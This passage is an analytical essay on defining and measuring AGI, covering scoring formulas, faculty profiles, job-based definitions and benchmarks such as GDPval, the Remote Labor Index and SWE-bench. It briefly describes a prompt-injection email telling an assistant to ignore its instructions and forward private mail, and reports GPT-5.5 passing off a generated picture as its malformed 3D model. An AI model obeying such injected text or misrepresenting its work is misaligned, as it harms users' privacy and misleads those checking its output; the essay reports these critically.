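Fourati treats these two results as points on a continuous scale. If the scores s₁ to s₁₀ each run from 0 to 1, their generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The lower the number p, the less strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. For two abilities scored at 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3 and the harmonic mean 0.18.

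Fourati avoids choosing one value of p by averaging the results over the whole range from −1 to 1.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati started from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. Using the current scores, which add up to 57%, would lower the final result by only about half a point.

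The table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but it should be 0. Fourati replaces every zero score with one in a million to avoid dividing by zero in the harmonic mean. The tenth root of one in a million is about a quarter, which is enough to lift the geometric mean well above zero. The choice of replacement also affects the headline figure. If it were one in a hundred, GPT-5's 24% would become about 36%, yet probably no memory test could distinguish a score of one in a million from one in a hundred.

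GPT-5's low score on the stricter measure comes almost entirely from its zero on memory storage. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, while its score on the stricter measure would jump from 24% to about 55%. Fourati considers the large gain appropriate because the successor has fixed a critical weakness. But it also means that a model could appear to advance dramatically towards AGI by gaining only a rather poor memory.

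Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier and unusually hard set of grid puzzles, and that these results are much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5's low result on Fourati's measure is mostly due to memory, while the puzzles test reasoning and don't require remembering anything from two days ago.

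Fourati is right that an ordinary average can hide a disabling gap. But a geometric mean goes too far, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Someone born deaf could score zero for auditory processing and therefore zero for general intelligence. Yet deaf people read, write and sign, and we can infer almost nothing about how well they think from their hearing. How much a weak ability matters depends partly on whether the person or system can get the same things done in another way.

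### Whether a notebook counts as memory

AI systems have workarounds too. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. For example, some systems use a long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, in place of long-term memory. A coding assistant might reread an entire codebase for each request because it retained nothing from the previous one. Systems can also use a search tool to make up for unreliable recall.

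They object to both on practical grounds. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can find the date of a battle, but it doesn't give the system a growing memory of its own dealings with a user. They suggest a real solution might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

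Deciding which workarounds to forbid is difficult. Many models reason by writing out intermediate steps, using their skill with language to make up for a limited ability to solve problems in one go. This also looks like a contortion, yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its automatic mode, which can reason this way. Written reasoning can also be slow and expensive, so speed and cost don't distinguish it from the forbidden workarounds. The ban on tools also assumes that a mind is a single unit. But a system might consist of several programs, none of them impressive alone, that together do whatever an educated person can do. If the tester switched off the record-keeping program, the others would fail, much as a person would fail with part of the brain disabled.

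A score of 100 might therefore be good evidence that a system is AGI, even if an AGI could score lower. *A Definition of AGI* can use a low score to show that a system is not AGI only if every AGI must score 100.

Much of this dispute could be settled by running the memory tests twice, once with the system's own notes available and once without, rather than by ruling the notes out in advance. A system's own notes about a user are very different from a web page that somebody else wrote. If the system consults its notes a week after a correction and lays out the invoice correctly, it has retained the correction in the sense that matters to the user. If the notes pile up until it can no longer find the right one, its score will fall, and Hendrycks and colleagues will have been right that such workarounds don't scale.

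Part of their concern still holds. Notes are good for names, preferences and procedures, but people also learn things they can't easily write down. Someone who has used the same awkward booking site fifty times gets quicker at it and may be unable to explain how. A system that starts each visit with a page of notes may lack that kind of learning, and questions about fictional people's hobbies won't show whether it does.

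### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026, partly because they thought earlier proposals, including *A Definition of AGI*, covered too little of human thinking and made weak comparisons with people. They also list ten mental abilities, which they call faculties, but draw them from across psychology and neuroscience rather than from CHC alone.

Eight of the faculties are basic:

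- perception, taking in information from the senses or from text
- generation, producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a distracting impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

This list covers the three-ability system more directly. Understanding code comes under perception, while writing code, controlling a computer and using tools come under generation. But generation covers only carrying out an action, not choosing a sensible one, which belongs to reasoning and planning. A system that clicks buttons accurately could still do badly on those if it decides to buy the wrong ticket.

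Burnell and colleagues propose an evaluation in three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. They keep the results for the ten faculties separate.

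According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so deafness, for example, wouldn't necessarily rule out general intelligence. They leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed a tenth of the total score.

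They are also less concerned with how memory works. They argue that the division into short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not apply to AI systems, so testers should measure how well a system keeps track of information over time. By that standard, a long context window or a notes file is acceptable as long as it works.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, and want the people in the comparison to have the same tools. This is fair, but if both sides can look up historical events, a history quiz measures searching rather than memory. Searching may well be more relevant to whether the three-ability system could do an assistant's work. To find out why the system failed, testers would still need to try it with some tools removed.

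### Scores for newer models

GPT-5 is an old model, and its 57% score is weak evidence of what the best systems of December 2026 can do. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full profile of a 2026 model under either framework.

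Existing results hint at what an ability-by-ability assessment of GPT-6 Astra would show. GPT-5 got no points for adapting to changing rules, an ability that Hendrycks and colleagues relate to ARC-AGI-3. Astra's near-perfect score on that benchmark suggests it would earn the missing point. Its memory score would probably depend heavily on the harness, as its ARC-AGI-3 score did. The AGI Society noted in September 2026 that Astra had not been tested directly on several proposed components of general intelligence.

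In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind launched a contest for new tests with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, offering $200,000 in prizes. The contest covered the five faculties where existing tests had the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April, and the organisers planned to announce results on 1 June. Good entries would supply only the first stage of the evaluation, because someone must still give the same tasks to a representative sample of people.

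These gaps make the three-ability system harder to judge, because its description gives the least detail about the same faculties. It is unclear whether the system would notice that it was unsure of a date before buying a non-refundable ticket, which requires metacognition, or realise from a client's short reply that the client was annoyed.

A later Google DeepMind test measures reliability. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the set of 544 prompts in November. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time they are asked. A profile based on average scores could miss this, since a system that books nine train tickets correctly and the tenth to the wrong city may still have an excellent average.

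### Which person sets the standard

The "well-educated adult" in *A Definition of AGI* is more accomplished than the phrase suggests. Full marks require multivariable calculus, a sense of rhythm and a score in the top tenth of people on Raven's matrices, so nine in ten people would lose marks on induction alone. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, which is a higher standard than having a degree.

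Burnell and colleagues compare AI systems with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Beating the sample's median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A machine that did this would have a more even profile of abilities than most people.

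The choice of standard can reverse a verdict. A system at the 55th percentile on everything would pass the median test, but on the other scale it would get only half marks for induction and so score below 100. If the three-ability system matched a highly proficient adult at everything except retaining what it learned from one day to the next, Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 90 out of 100, which many people would call close to AGI. Burnell and colleagues would find it far behind almost everyone in their sample on memory and conclude that it lacked human generality.

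## Comparing an AI with a worker

Several well-known definitions of AGI, beginning with Gubrud's in 1997, set the same standard for machines that employers usually set for job applicants, which is whether they can do the job. A definition based on jobs doesn't need a list of mental faculties, but it has to specify which jobs count and how well the machine must do them.

### How much work is enough

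Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his requirement that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The test would measure progress by the "fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

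Nilsson listed a sample of 22 jobs, including paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate them all, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" About half of the jobs need a body, so a system that codes small projects, acts across the web and understands images could do half of them at most. Proofreading is probably the only desk job on the list that those three abilities come close to covering.

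Nilsson later relaxed the test. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he decided that it should be whether we could automate the jobs, because many of them will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The change also makes sense economically, because people could keep jobs that machines are able to do. Suppose a machine is ten times as good as a person at design and twice as good at bookkeeping. If its time is limited, its owner may still do best to keep it on design and pay a person to do the books.

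MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial licence. It concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably nobody could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But a machine with general intelligence, near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train itself for all of them. The exams would then measure its ability to learn as much as its existing skill.

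OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is easier to meet than Nilsson's test in that the system can fail at some work, but harder in that it must outperform people rather than just do acceptable work. The definition doesn't specify how to measure "most". For example, a system that outperformed every lawyer and programmer but could do nothing else would cover a larger share of wages than of working hours.

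Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as machines outperforming humans at every task. On a literal reading, a system that failed to outperform humans at even one task would not qualify.

The $10-an-hour standard in the LessWrong discussion came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He described an AI that, running on hardware that costs $10 an hour, "strictly dominates hiring a remote human for any task", meaning a customer would have no reason to prefer the person for any remote task.

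| Definition | How much work | How well | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | the jobs people ordinarily do, with credit for a fraction | acceptably | included |
| OpenAI's charter | most economically valuable work | better than humans | not excluded |
| High-level machine intelligence | every task | better than humans | included |
| Christiano's standard | every task a remote worker could do | better value than a person, at $10 an hour of hardware | excluded |

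Christiano called his standard very hard and expected AI to meet it only long after AI systems were driving most technical progress in software, hardware and robotics. He also pointed out that a system could fail because demand for AI had pushed up the price of computing, which means the same software might qualify one year and not the next.

The commenter who found eight A100 chips for $8.80 an hour had therefore addressed only price, the easier half of the standard. The other half requires a system to do every remote task, not just the work of an executive assistant. A system could do that job better than any assistant and still fail because it can't edit a wedding video.

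The three-ability system, as described, doesn't meet any of these four definitions. This is a weak result because the system could fall just short of all four or far short of them.

### The $100 billion test

For years, the definition of AGI also had legal consequences, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore needed a more precise definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. Willison (2026) traces how the wording changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

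In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had made an undisclosed agreement the previous year on what would count as AGI. OpenAI would achieve it only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026, they said that the contractual definition was unchanged.

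The link to AGI then disappeared. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted wording that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports its removal.

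A profit test is attractive in a contract because accountants can measure profits, but it is a poor definition of AGI because a system's profits depend on its rivals. A system worth $100 billion to a monopolist might earn very little if another company gave away an equally good one.

### Interns and executive assistants

People who want a more concrete standard often compare AI with an intern or an executive assistant. Most readers know roughly what these workers do, and an employer can easily find out what they cost. The comparison also replaces a puzzling question about intelligence with a practical one about whether the work would be worth paying for.

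A job is more than a list of tasks. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task. This gap is odd if jobs consist entirely of tasks. Sarma and colleagues warn that a question's framing can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years, but that would explain only part of the gap. Some respondents were probably thinking of the parts of a job that no one writes down, such as noticing that a task needs doing.

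Employers hire interns partly to train them and to see whom they might want to keep, so they tolerate clumsy early work in the hope that it will improve. An AI system that matched an intern's work but never improved might be good value for money, but it would lack much of what makes an intern worth hiring. An intern is also a low standard for finished work, since someone more senior usually checks an intern's work.

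The main difficulty in using an AI as an executive assistant is trust. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post from Second Thoughts, proposes that AI will have reached the level of an executive assistant when significant numbers of people rely on it to screen correspondence, answer routine emails, manage appointments and book travel. The job requires long-term memory of the employer's preferences, unfinished requests and past dealings with other people. It also requires resistance to manipulation. If a stranger emailed the AI telling it to ignore its instructions and forward a month of the employer's private messages, it would have to refuse, as almost any human assistant would.

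The description of the three-ability system includes neither of these qualities, nor the judgement to decide which caller may interrupt a meeting. Many people would happily let a system book their train but not read all their mail, even if it could do both equally well.

Jobs also change as AI improves. Second Thoughts gives the example of open-source software projects, which publish lists of requested improvements. The share of open requests that an AI can handle is a poor measure of progress, because once AI can handle a request, someone will use it to complete that request. The requests that remain are the ones AI can't handle, so the score stays near zero however good AI becomes. Similarly, an assistant whose software books all the travel will spend the day on other work, which makes it harder for an AI to match an assistant.

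### The cost of supervision

Whether a system is worth hiring depends heavily on how much checking it needs. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An AI does it correctly 70% of the time, a person needs 10 minutes to check each result, and the person redoes the failures by hand. The expected human time is

10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes

The AI saves just over half of the person's time, although it fails three tasks in ten. The table gives the expected minutes for other success rates and checking times.

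| AI succeeds | 5-minute check | 10-minute check | 20-minute check | 40-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47 | 52 | 62 | 82 |
| 50% | 35 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| 70% | 23 | 28 | 38 | 58 |
| 90% | 11 | 16 | 26 | 46 |
| 99% | 6 | 11 | 21 | 41 |

Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes, and the worker checks the AI's result and redoes the task if the AI failed. Using the AI saves time only if checking takes less than the success rate multiplied by 60 minutes, which is 42 minutes at a 70% success rate and 18 minutes at 30%. When the AI rarely fails, checking accounts for nearly all the time the worker still spends. If checking takes 10 minutes, halving it saves about as much time as raising the success rate from 90% to 99%, roughly five minutes per task.

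The calculation assumes that the person checking the work catches every mistake. If the checker misses one in five failed tasks, the expected time falls to 24.4 minutes because there is less to redo, but 6% of all tasks are delivered with mistakes. An employer who looked only at hours would see this as an improvement.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did the same calculation with measured times in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. Their experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, and its result beat the human one 39% of the time. An expert who reviewed every attempt and redid the tasks where GPT-5's result didn't win would have worked only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than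 without AI.

These figures are rather strict, because they count every result that failed to beat the expert's as a failure. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version. But they rated roughly 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes. If an assistant has access to a bank account, its mistakes could cost more than all the time it saves is worth.

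### Tests on paid work

GDPval is a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In a typical task, the AI receives a request and some files, and must produce a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

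When the test was released in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, the top score was 74%, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI.

More recent results mostly compare models with one another. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs models on the public tasks and gives each an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, as in chess. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, first with 1866 points, although the next two models are within the margin of error. The scale sets another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points. On the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would beat that model about 82% of the time, but the rating doesn't measure how often it would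 beat a professional.

A model can also improve in general but get worse at this kind of work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied for first in its overall index but scored about 45 points below its predecessor on an earlier version of the GDPval ranking. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so Astra may have been stopping too soon.

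AI agents look much less capable in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests them on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music, data analysis and games. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

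The newest published scores, from July 2026, are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the gain since launch comes from a better harness, which provides more software, allows up to 24 hours per project, and adds a second agent to criticise the first one's work. GPT-6 Astra came out after these tests, so the best current systems may well do better.

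| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | professionals wrote them, based on their work | mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Top score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The kind of output a project requires probably explains more of the gap than the project's length. Results on GDPval seem to support length as an explanation, since the models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took people longer. Models finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes, yet failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Brand and Burnham also note that AI models are generally weaker at work that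 involves images and sound than at text.

The index also shows how hard it can be to check an AI's work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and presented it as a view of its 3D model, which was malformed. A client would have had to open the model to discover the flaw. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human evaluators, the judge credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times the true figure.

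Price also matters, especially for Christiano's standard. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt used the full amount, each accepted project would cost about $950, while the freelancers' projects cost $633 on average. The true figure is lower because most attempts stayed under the limit, but it still includes the cost of the five in six attempts that fail.

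Neither test closely resembles an executive assistant's job. GDPval leaves out work that involves communication between people, personal information or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require human interaction. Both give the system everything it needs at the start. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Busy employers often leave out such details too.

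GDPval is more relevant to the three-ability system than the Remote Labor Index, because the system doesn't have to produce films or 3D models. Poor results on the Remote Labor Index would still be evidence against any claim that the system could replace remote workers in general.

### Whether earning power shows intelligence

A product can earn billions of dollars without being close to AGI, as a popular smartphone does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more broadly that definitions such as OpenAI's reduce complex scientific and social questions to economic measures.

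The smartphone example is a strong objection to the $100 billion test but a weaker one to Nilsson's, which depends on what a machine can do, not on how much profit it makes. A phone makes money by being useful to people who then do the work themselves. It doesn't take a request from a client and return a finished report.

Defenders of job-based tests can add that jobs require several abilities at once. Second Thoughts points out that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam although it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning needed to practise law. An exam can test legal knowledge alone, but a lawyer has to apply that knowledge while remembering what the client said last month and noticing what the other side has left out. This is a good reason to prefer jobs to exams, but it only partly supports GDPval, because a task that arrives with all its files and instructions leaves out some of what makes the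 job hard.

Even a whole job may not require much intelligence from a machine. Telephone operators once connected calls by hand, which took attention, memory and tact. Automatic exchanges replaced them by connecting calls in a different way that needed none of these. Parts of an assistant's job could be automated similarly, for example if airlines and hotels made booking so easy for software that it required hardly any judgement.

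A machine that replaces one kind of worker is weak evidence of general intelligence, because engineers may have found a shortcut for that job. The evidence is much stronger if the same machine can also do the work of a paralegal, a geographer and a convention planner, since engineers are unlikely to have found a separate shortcut for each.

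## Coding small projects and the comparison with an intern

People say "it can code" about very different kinds of work. A contest problem includes nearly everything the programmer needs to know, while an intern working in a product's large codebase has to discover most of it on the job. These differences complicate judging programming, even though it seems the easiest of the three abilities to test because anyone can check whether a program runs.

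| Work | Instructions | Who checks | What the programmer must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | exact inputs, outputs and time limits | an automatic judge with hidden tests | almost nothing |
| Described bug | the symptom, plus code that mostly works | tests in a benchmark, a maintainer in practice | where the cause lies and what else depends on it |
| Small project | what the result is for and its main features | the client, by using it | what the client left out, and how any unfamiliar tools work |
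| Intern's work | a goal, often a vague one | a supervisor who knows the code | the project's conventions and history, over weeks |

The three-ability system builds small projects, which can be easier than fixing bugs because there is no old code to break. But nobody has written tests to check the result. A dentist who asks for a booking page may forget to mention that two patients can't book the same slot, and may not notice until two patients arrive for the same appointment.

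### How the main tests work

AlphaCode, one of the programs in the original LessWrong comment, shows how much the contest format helps a machine. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that it wrote up to a million candidate programs for a problem, threw out those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. It ranked around the middle of the human contestants, a result that later systems have far surpassed. The method depends on testing many attempts instantly and without consequences, which an assistant can't do when it books a dentist appointment.

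SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests systems on 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets a report or request, along with the code as it stood before the human fix, and writes a change. The change succeeds if it passes the tests that accompanied the human fix and doesn't break features that already worked. The best model in the original paper solved about 2% of the tasks. By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, was about 81%.

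OpenAI then stopped reporting its scores on that set. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it described an audit of 138 tasks that its models often failed. At least 59% of them had flawed tests or descriptions, so a correct solution could fail. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A result of 81% is therefore hard to interpret, because flawed tasks can lower a score while memorized fixes can raise it.

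Newer benchmarks have partly taken its place. Cross (2026) reports in *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of autonomous coding. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Agents type commands to a computer and may have to build a program from its source code, recover damaged files or train a small model. A script then checks only the final state of the machine. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on version 4.0. The builders of such tests choose tasks that are hard for current models, so this score doesn't show how often it would fail at small projects in general.

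Terminal-Bench has some of the variety of small projects, but each task's author has already decided exactly what counts as success. None of these scores shows whether a system would anticipate a problem that nobody specified, such as two patients booking the same dentist at the same time.

### Whether anyone would accept the code

The maintainers who decide which changes go into a project want code that passes the tests, is readable, follows the project's style and includes its own tests and documentation. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, written by AI agents. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

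Maintainers approved only about two-thirds of the original human fixes when they reviewed them without knowing that the projects had already accepted them, and METR's estimate allows for this. Unlike an intern, the agents got only one attempt and no comments. A new programmer's first submission often comes back with corrections, and some of the agents' rejected changes probably needed only an hour more work. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

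The result matters most for the comparison with an intern. A florist who wants a stock-control script may never read the code, so they have little reason to care about its style. But in a large codebase, other people will have to change the code later, and code that works today can still make their job harder.

### Whether AI made programmers faster

If an AI system is like a helpful junior colleague, programmers who have one should get more done. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, expected to take about two hours on average, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

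In one study, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust programmers' impressions of how much AI helps them, including impressions from inside AI companies.

It is weaker evidence that the AI of the time was bad at coding. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and much of what they knew had never been written down. Developers in that position often lose time to a human intern too, at least in the first month. But an intern gradually learns the project, whereas the AI tools started most tasks with no more information about it than before.

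Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, and the range again included no effect.

METR considered even these figures unreliable, because the tools had become too popular to test properly. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial likely understated the benefit. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than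 in early 2025, but couldn't determine from its data by how much.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *OpenAI's Plan*, took the plan to mean an AI that could handle entire research projects by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

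On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference later that month (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under a person's direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

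Much of the published evidence concerns how heavily the researchers use agents:

- By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.
- Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.
- Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.
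- Fewer people asked colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, so it does not mean three extra employees per researcher. The figure is also easy to reach, because one agent running around the clock supplies three eight-hour workdays a day, whether or not it produces anything useful. The rise in experiments is ambiguous too, because OpenAI acknowledges that it had far more computing power than in 2025.

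OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July on both easier and harder tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Four to eight hours is about the length of a small project, but shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. The need for intervention doesn't refute the claim, since the definition allows human direction without limiting how much. OpenAI's figure doesn't distinguish between one intervention and ten, although a supervisor would hardly notice stepping in once during an intern's day and might prefer to do the work alone if they had to step in ten times.

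Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. This is a fair reason for caution, though OpenAI's statement also discloses many limitations. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and reports that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. People set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

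OpenAI has probably met its own definition. But the word "intern" suggests more than the definition requires, because people expect an intern to need less direction in the tenth week than in the first.

### Google's figures on human steering

A month later, Google reached a more cautious conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on that model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

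This is compatible with another of Google's figures, which counts something different. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024. If an engineer explains what a change should do, rejects the first attempt and approves the second, AI has written all of the code under a person's direction. Developers also review the AI's code, so a person may have looked at many of the remaining 12% of changes before they went in.

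In the talk *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026), Benoit Schillings, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, describes the same shift in the programmer's job, from writing code to specifying and verifying it. Specifying and verifying are the columns of the table above that get harder from one row to the next. Contest organisers do both jobs, but in an ordinary company someone on the staff has to do them.

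Faster coding may also do little for a whole project. The Decoder mentions a complicated code migration at Google that agents and developers finished six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a research project and becomes six times as fast. The project then takes

0.70 + 0.30 / 6 = 0.75

of its former time, a saving of a quarter. Even instant coding would leave 70%. If researchers then have to wait for computers to run their experiments, some of the saving disappears. OpenAI expects the same effect, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of its researchers' time and holding back progress.

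*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October finding of "no significant acceleration". Development may have sped up in the intervening month, or he may have meant that AI now contributes to most of the work, which can be true without the whole process going much faster. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment of whether development had accelerated.

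### Whether coding is a general ability

We could still learn more about a system from its coding than coding's share of an assistant's duties suggests, because programs can do other kinds of work. A system that is bad at arithmetic can write a calculator, and one that can't keep track of 400 invoices can build a database. On this argument, coding is more like a way of getting skills than a single skill, because a system that can program can make a tool for any other task a computer can do.

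The engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves, but they wrote a program that did. A machine that could write such a program would hardly need to be good at chess itself.

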